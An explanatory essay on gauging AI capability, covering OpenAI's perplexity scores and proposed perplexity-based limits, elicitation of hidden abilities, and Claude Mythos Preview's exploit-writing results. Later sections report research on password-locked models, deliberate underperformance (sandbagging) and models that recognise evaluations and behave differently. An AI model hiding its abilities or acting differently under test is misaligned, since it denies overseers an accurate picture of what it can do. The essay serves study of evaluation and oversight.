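Compression should require intelligence because some text is hard to predict without reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective finally names the murderer. To predict that name, a reader has to have followed the clues. Similarly, the best way to predict the answers in a book of sums is to do the arithmetic.

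The murderer's name is only one of perhaps 100,000 tokens in the novel. If there are five suspects, a model that guesses at random gives the right name a probability of 1/5, and one that has solved the mystery gives it a probability close to 1. Solving the mystery therefore lowers the model's average error over the novel by only about 0.000016, far less than the model could gain by predicting commas slightly better.

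### The scores OpenAI published

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because this code is private, a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the web. The published series starts with GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* also describes the scores of about 0.76 and 0.68 to 0.7 in Pachocki's post. The perplexities and probabilities below assume natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

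| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
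| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in predicting each token multiply over a long text. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the typical probability of the correct token rose by only about three percentage points. But for a file of 1,000 tokens, GPT-4 would give the whole sequence a probability more than 10^34 times as high as GPT-3.5 would.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a text-prediction error of about 0.76. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki said that answers to long-standing questions then arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects more new abilities to appear at an error between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Reaching that range would take a further reduction of 0.06 to 0.08, compared with 0.08 between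 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Developers can often forecast a model's text-prediction error. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final error on internal code by extrapolating from much smaller training runs. But the company could not tell from that error what the model would be able to do. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that the model's abilities would appear at these scores, and Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

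Even in hindsight, the series shows that the abilities appeared as the error fell, but not that a particular level of error produces a particular ability. OpenAI could observe abilities only at the scores of models it had built, so the mathematical results might have begun at 0.78 if it had built a model with that score. The upgraded model may also have had better later training.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

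In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, released between them, had a time horizon on METR's tests dozens of times as long as GPT-4's. Someone who followed only log-perplexity could have concluded that OpenAI's models hardly improved from 2023 to late 2025.

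Most of the missing progress came from training models to reason at length before answering. Pachocki accepts that such training increases what they can do without lowering their perplexity. In a perplexity test, a model has to predict each token immediately. If a text contains "731 × 468 =", the model has to assign probabilities to the digits that follow without writing out any working. A reasoning model may reliably get the answer, 342,108, if it can work through the multiplication first, but the test doesn't measure that ability.

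In principle, testers could let a model think before every prediction. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Eric Zelikman and colleagues trained a small model to do something like this, and the thinking helped most with the tokens that were hardest to predict. But thinking before each of a million tokens would take a lot of compute, and the score would depend on how long the tester let the model think.

Pachocki can also reply that GPT-4 already had much of the potential, and that later training brought it out. OpenAI could test this by taking GPT-4's base model, the model as it was after pretraining, and giving it the later training that GPT-5.2 received. If the result were about as capable as GPT-5.2, log-perplexity would look like a good measure of what a model could become. If it were much weaker, the two base models would have to differ in some way that log-perplexity doesn't reflect.

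Neither result would make log-perplexity a good measure of what a model can do today. A measure of potential could still help a developer notice that its AI had surpassed people, by giving some warning. But that warning would have come in 2023, with no indication of which abilities to expect or how long they would take to bring out.

According to thezvi, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was huge. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

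### Tokenizers, test data and the shape of the graph

Companies split text into tokens in different ways, which affects the average error per token. Suppose two models each have a total error of 900 on a file of 4,000 characters. One model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so the model scores 0.90. The other's uses longer tokens and splits it into 900, so that model scores 1.00 and looks worse. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.225.

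This may have affected OpenAI's own series. thezvi relays a concern that the scores may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For example, if the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a later model that scored 0.91 would have scored about 0.86 with the old one. That difference of 0.05 is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a correction could show some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 after all.

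Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on a test made of code than one trained on more law and medicine, even if the two are equally intelligent. OpenAI's models may have a further advantage on code that earlier OpenAI models helped to write. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki concedes that a test made of code is a bad guide to the overall abilities of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

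He says companies can find ways to compare themselves once they agree to be transparent, according to Mint. Microsoft has already attempted one comparison, testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and reporting a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supports OpenAI's effort, but PYMNTS reports that he doesn't consider different companies' scores directly comparable.

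A neutral organisation could reduce these problems by keeping a varied collection of unpublished text and running every company's model on it. thezvi thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because at first the most useful information is how each company's own scores change over time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. How much that matters depends on the number of tokens. If the errors on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, a test of 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.02, a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a million tokens, it would be 0.002. Comparing models on the same text removes some of this noise, but the similarity between tokens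 in the same file increases it.

Leaked test data could distort the score more. Suppose a model's true score is 0.80, but 5% of the test text was in its training data and the model memorised that part perfectly. It would score 0.76. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but a company that relies on one small private dataset would need to rule out leaks before treating a fall of 0.04 as a jump in intelligence.

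### The unknown floor

No model can bring its log-perplexity down to zero. Code sometimes contains random identifiers, and no amount of intelligence will predict 32 random characters. Comments and variable names also reflect choices that a programmer could easily have made differently. Cross-entropy therefore has two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor with the same information. D is the extra error due to what the model doesn't know. Only D can fall, and nobody knows how large it is. How much a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 matters depends on H, the lowest error any model could reach.

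| | If H is 0.60 | If H is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable error at 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Avoidable error at 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Reduction | 50% | 14% |

Researchers have tried to estimate the floor by training many models of different sizes and extending the curve. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 1.69 for a large collection of mostly web text. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and got about 1.82. The gap between these estimates is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale, although the estimates aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores on code. Both estimates are of where the curve levels off for one type of model, and a better type might go lower.

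Mint reports that Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the lowest possible error, even though each small gain will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence. This is plausible because models learn the easy patterns first, and the hard ones affect few tokens. But it makes the measure least informative for the models that developers would most need to assess. If a score fell from 0.62 to 0.61, the change might reflect a large leap in intelligence, better guesses about indentation or an accident of the test data, and the developer would need other tests to find out which.

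### How well people predict text

People can predict text too, so their log-perplexity can be compared with models', unlike a general factor extracted from models' scores. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a person to guess a text one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space, and to keep guessing each character until they got it right. In one sentence of 102 characters, the person's first guess was correct 79 times.

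Shannon calculated bounds on the entropy of English from the number of guesses people needed to identify the next character. When people could see the previous 100 characters, the bounds were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Choosing at random among 27 characters would give 4.75 bits. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King instead had people bet on the next character, which shows how confident they are, and estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits.

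In 2019, GPT-2 scored 0.98 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 characters. That is better than the 1.3 scored by Shannon's human subjects, but they read a different text, and encyclopedia articles may be more predictable. OpenAI's scores aren't comparable with either, because they measure error per token on code, which is much more repetitive than prose.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models directly in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). One experiment measured how often people correctly guessed the next token in passages from the web. The other estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so participants saw two candidates, one of them the real next token, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. In both experiments, people did worse than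 even GPT-3 Ada, a small model that OpenAI had offered since 2020.

The participants had little practice at an unnatural task, while the models had trained on it billions of times. People also rarely need to turn what they know into exact probabilities. They might do better with years of training, but that is another reason not to use next-token prediction to decide who is smarter. Ada beat people at it but could barely keep an essay coherent. By this test, models were smarter than humans years before GPT-4, though hardly anyone thought so at the time.

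A model that predicts text better than people do may still have more to learn. Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A chemist reporting the result of an experiment can copy it from an instrument, but a model predicting that result must work it out from its knowledge of chemistry. Because the text contains the correct result, it can be used to check predictions beyond the level of the best experts, without anyone having to grade them.

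The text used to score a model includes people's mistakes. If programmers put a certain bug in 5% of their loops, the ideal predictor assigns that bug a 5% probability. Even a model that always writes correct loops has to predict other people's incorrect ones to score well. Likewise, a model can score well on web text by accurately predicting a popular falsehood. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have made the related objection that a low error score doesn't prove accuracy.

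Log-perplexity might still help a developer guess when the next ability will appear. The developer could use other tests to find the first model to overtake experts at translation, programming or research mathematics, and record that model's log-perplexity as a reference point. These reference points would differ between abilities, however, and a change in later training could shift all of them.

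### Limits based on perplexity

Besides transparency, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

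Perplexity has some practical advantages for this purpose. Developers can forecast it before training starts and calculate it during pretraining, long before anyone knows what the finished model can do. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee speaking personally, who called it a better basis for limits than computing power alone, since much recent progress seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. thezvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called it a natural metric to track.

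A perplexity limit would also give a company in a hurry a reason to make its model look weaker, whereas on an ordinary benchmark companies want their models to look as strong as possible. The company could train on less of the kind of text that the test uses, which would worsen its model's score without much loss of ability elsewhere. Or it could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend its money on reinforcement learning instead. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, which shows how much a model could improve without the limit applying.

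On November 30, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. In a separate post, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

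The comparison with IQ leaves out the fact that an IQ score is meaningful because it ranks a person against other people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by testing large samples of people, so someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of them. A log-perplexity of 0.76 doesn't show how a model compares with people. Researchers could easily measure a human average on the same code, but the 2022 experiments suggest that models passed it long ago.

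Altman and Brockman would base the criteria for going beyond their first threshold mainly on whether developers can still monitor their models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. They don't base the threshold itself on a comparison with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company didn't. A limit of 0.70 would be precise enough to check, at least on an agreed text. But a developer could only say how much smarter than people a model at 0.70 was by building it, or something close to it, and testing what it could do.

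## Abilities discovered only after a model was trained

Testing a model may not reveal everything it can do. OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. The model wrote fluent prose but failed nearly all the school arithmetic problems that took more than one step. In 2022 researchers showed that the same model solved many more of them if it wrote out its working, so for about two years its scores had understated what it could do.

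### How people found step-by-step reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight example questions before each new one. The examples included the steps leading to each answer, whereas an ordinary prompt would have included only the final answers. Large models then wrote similar steps for the new question.

Writing down each step probably helps because the model doesn't have to reach the answer in one go, just as working on paper helps a person multiply 731 by 468. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of an equation, which gave them extra tokens but no reasoning. In another test, the models wrote the steps after the answer. Neither method worked much better than an ordinary prompt.

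A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect from adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without any examples. The score of the model text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

Those often-quoted figures come from text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so they don't show what GPT-3 could do in 2020. But Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 on MultiArith.

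| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 44.3% | 93.0% |

Adding step-by-step working to the examples raised the original model's score from 8.1% to 44.3% without any change to the model, so it had had that ability since 2020. The rest of the rise to 93.0% came from the newer model. The phrase alone added about 16 points to the original model's score, and switching to the newer model alone added about 14. Together they added 75 points, so the later training seems to have made the model much better at using the phrase.

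A few people had noticed the effect earlier. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, posted examples of characters doing arithmetic better when asked to explain each step. Kojima and colleagues credit Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell with a similar phrase in 2021, which Reynolds and McDonell tried on a simple arithmetic problem but did not test systematically. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions earlier work by Maxwell Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad". Players saw the ability within weeks of GPT-3's release, but it was much longer before anyone measured it properly or most researchers heard of it.

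The benefit of adding "Let's think step by step" was easy to miss. When Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on text-davinci-002, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." On a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, the step-by-step phrase raised the score only from 1.5% to 2.3%. On a test of common sense, it lowered text-davinci-002's score from 68.8% to 64.6%. A developer who had tried the phrase on a small model to save money, or on the wrong kind of question, would have had good reason to drop it.

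PaLM, a Google model from 2022, scored 12.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when given only the question. Adding a phrase that told it to think step by step raised its score to 43.0%. Another technique, in which researchers had the model answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer, raised it to 70.1%. Anyone who took either of the first two scores as a measure of PaLM's ability would have underestimated it.

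Developers later trained models to reason this way without a special prompt. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results at OpenAI to mid-2023 and describes the training as unlocking an ability pretrained models already had. He and a colleague spent the night of those results at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. The first model trained this way to be released to the public was o1-preview, in September 2024.

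### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and called this an emergent ability. Wei and another group of researchers extended this claim to other abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then the score jumped. If abilities really appear this way, developers can't foresee them by testing small models, much as Vinge imagined.

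Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo countered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers wholly right |
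|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.70 to 0.90 lifts the score from almost nothing to 12%, and raising it to 0.99 adds another 70 points. The ability would therefore seem to appear suddenly if only wholly correct answers were recorded, even though a count of wrong tokens would show steady improvement. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model at 0.70 has a 92% chance of getting none right and so scoring the same as a model with no ability at all.

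When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, the jump in its scores largely turned into a gradual rise. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They then made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with similarly strict rules.

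Jason Wei replied in 2023 that the strict rule is often the one people care about. If you ask what 15 + 23 is, you want 38, and 37 is no use. Similarly, a computer program with one wrong token in 20 may not run at all. I think both sides are right, because a model can become useful quite suddenly even if a developer who measured partial progress might have seen it coming.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A model that hasn't learned to carry digits will get several digits wrong in the same sum, so even its partial score may jump once it learns. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that, even under smoother scoring rules, performance on some tasks stayed near chance until text-prediction error fell below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument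 therefore explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

### Predicting abilities before training

If small models show partial progress, developers should sometimes be able to forecast what a large one will do. OpenAI managed this for GPT-4 in 2023. Its report describes forecasting the model's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast used the logarithm of the success rate, which separates 0.1% from 1% even though both look like failure on an ordinary graph.

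In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when larger models would show it without the extra training. In some cases the estimates were accurate for models with up to four times as much pretraining compute. Successive generations of models may differ by more than that.

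Work published in 2025 was mostly discouraging about forecasting. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues explained that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40. The model picks that answer if every wrong option has a probability of 0.20, but not if one of them has risen to 0.45.

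Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalysed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained copies of the same small model from different random starting points and found that, at some sizes, only a few copies learned a skill. A company that can afford only one large training run can't know in advance whether its model will learn such a skill.

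Developers still had this problem in 2026. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. Anthropic tracked its overall progress with its own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview reports that this progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts split the data. A straight line through the scores of earlier models would therefore have underestimated Mythos Preview, and it wouldn't have shown which skills would improve most.

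### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview stood out in computer security. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, largely because it was skilled at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. Even without explicit training, the model could have had a lot of indirect preparation. A model that learns to fix bugs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. In a few tests, Mythos Preview referred to published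 explanations of how to attack known flaws.

According to Anthropic, early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities, and the company carried out a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement.

Anthropic's staff found the extent of Mythos Preview's security skills partly by repeating old tests. They had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic describes the formal version of this test as 250 trials, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 72%.

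The effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described may partly explain this. An exploit works only if every step works. If an exploit had ten independent steps, a model that got each right 60% of the time would succeed in 0.6% of attempts, and one that got each right 97% of the time would succeed in 74%. Opus 4.6 could already find the flaws, which means much of the skill was there before the success rate rose sharply.

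Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, so they represent fewer than 181 separate discoveries. The test also left out some of the browser's usual defences. When testers removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on its earlier score. A small change to a test can therefore reveal ability in one model while making the task harder for another.

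Anthropic's staff also gave the model real software and essentially asked it to find a security flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers without security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Previously unreported flaws were a particularly good test because the model couldn't have memorised them. Software could confirm many of them automatically, as the proof checker Lean does with proofs.

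An AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost almost $20,000. If only one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a tester who can afford ten runs has about a 1% chance of finding one, and would probably report that the model couldn't find such flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In these tasks, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

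| Measure on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full attacks completed in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The first measure shows Mythos Preview doing something that no earlier model could, while the second shows it getting about 38% further than Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate well, since three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

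The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. In other respects, the test probably underestimated the model. Its results were still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the part that would have tested its skill with those systems.

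Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. A tie means little on a saturated benchmark such as Cybench, where Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the 35 challenges Anthropic used. If GPT-5.5 was as good, that would fit Anthropic's account, because a second company's general improvements would have led to the same skill. Whether a catastrophe follows a release also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has, not only on what it can do.

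Anthropic noticed this ability far sooner than researchers noticed step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. By 2026 the company had repeatable tests, software that could quickly confirm a success, and a team looking for security skills. It would have had none of these for an ability such as giving better military advice.

### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

With natural abilities like these, nobody knows how much testers have missed. Researchers can get around this by hiding a skill in a model and seeing how much of it they can recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password. A simple measure of success is the share they closed of the gap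 between the model's scores with and without the password. The experiment by Burns and colleagues used the same kind of measure.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the whole skill. Training on one kind of task could also bring out skill at others. A handful of examples is unlikely to teach a model a difficult skill from scratch, so the model probably already had it. With thousands of examples, it would have been harder to tell whether training had drawn out an existing skill or taught a new one.

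Reinforcement learning often worked too, even when the researchers had no good examples. But they warned that recovering a hidden skill may be unreliable without high-quality examples, which people might be unable to provide if the skill exceeded their own. A developer trying to find out whether a model is smarter than humans would face this problem. Reinforcement learning also requires a way to grade answers, and it has little to reinforce if the model never produces a good one.

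Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including on models with a lock that was harder to remove. Changing the prompt recovered hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered hidden coding skills. A tester who can prompt a model but not train it might therefore miss a skill that the developer could find.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team make some models underperform and another team try to identify them. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in the underperforming models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the second team could not conclude from an improvement that a model had been made to underperform. The training is still useful to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because improvement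 in the other models means it brought out ability that ordinary tests had missed.

These results may be too optimistic. The researchers knew what they had hidden and what the full score was, so they knew when to stop looking. They had also added each lock with a short round of training, so another short round may be enough to remove it. A skill that a model acquired in pretraining and never needed afterwards could be harder or easier to reach. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models can often recognise tests, and models may perform differently when they do.

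### How much elicitation used to add

Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such gains in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) by asking how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. They covered better prompts, tools, software that lets a model work through a task in stages, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and small amounts of further training.

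Suppose a better prompt raises a model's test score from 40% to 55%. If reaching 55% with the old prompt would take ten times as much computing power in training, the better prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of ten. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they studied had gains of more than five on the relevant benchmark, and some more than 20. The techniques that required further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

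Those estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built many of the techniques into ordinary training, and applying them to a 2026 model would add less. Each estimate also applies only to particular tasks. A calculator, for example, may help a model a lot with arithmetic and not at all with translation. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain also don't necessarily give a 25-fold gain together, because they may fix the same mistakes. But the software around a model could still produce large gains in 2026, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

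### Estimating what nobody has found

The natural cases here are all abilities that somebody eventually discovered. They can't include an ability of GPT-3 that nobody has found, for example, so they give only a lower bound on how many abilities developers miss. They also can't show what fraction developers miss, because nobody knows how many abilities there are in total.

Developers could improve on this by keeping old models and retesting them as techniques get better. For example, the original GPT-3's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose more than fivefold once researchers added worked steps to the examples in its prompt. Retesting many models on many tasks would show how large the underestimates usually are and how long they last. But the later scores could also be underestimates, and developers would get the answer years after they needed it.

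A faster method would be to have two teams search the same new model independently. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many bugs they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 unexpected abilities, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the abilities on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of the total, which would then be about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

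The estimate of how many abilities remain undiscovered assumes that the teams search independently and that every ability is equally easy to find. Both teams would probably start with programming and mathematics, so their lists would overlap more than lists from independent searches, and the estimate would be too low. An ability that neither team would think to look for wouldn't affect the calculation.

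## How developers judge their own most capable models

Developers have limited time to search a new model for hidden abilities before deciding whether to release it. They test it, ask staff what they think of it and look at records of how employees use it. They then compare what they find with a safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists abilities that would call for stronger safeguards.

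Neither policy has a threshold for being smarter than humans. The closest threshold is for the ability to do AI research. A model that could replace the people who built it, or make them much faster, would have matched humans at a demanding job. Developers should also find this ability easier to judge than most, because they employ hundreds of AI researchers.

### Tests that stopped being useful

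Much of the evidence appears in system cards, the reports developers publish alongside their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists small research tasks such as making low-level chip code run faster, training a language model and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

Such tests soon became too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down. (He is the blogger known as thezvi.)

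Harder tests haven't stayed difficult for long either. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic told METR an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November, solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. The early version also nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had scored between half and three quarters.

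### Asking the staff

In its surveys, Anthropic has mostly asked respondents whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, perhaps after three months' work on the software around it, and how much more productive the model made them.

| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Median estimate of own productivity with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
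| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None said yes | 2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None said yes, after follow-up | 2 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One said it already could; four gave it an even chance within three months | About 4 times (separate poll of 130 research staff) |

The figure of four comes from a March 2026 poll reported by gentic.news. Respondents' estimates varied widely. For Opus 4.5, a few very high estimates raised the mean above three, although the median was two.

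Some of the 16 people who assessed Opus 4.6 at first gave answers suggesting that it might be good enough. When Anthropic followed up with them, they said they had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic didn't do this for Mythos Preview, though it suspected that following up would again have lowered the numbers.

Checking whether people understood a question is sensible, but checking only the alarming answers biases the result. Suppose that five of 16 people say yes, two of them because they misread the question, and that two of the 11 who say no also misread it. If everyone had understood the question, five would still have said yes. A company that questions only those who said yes will count three.

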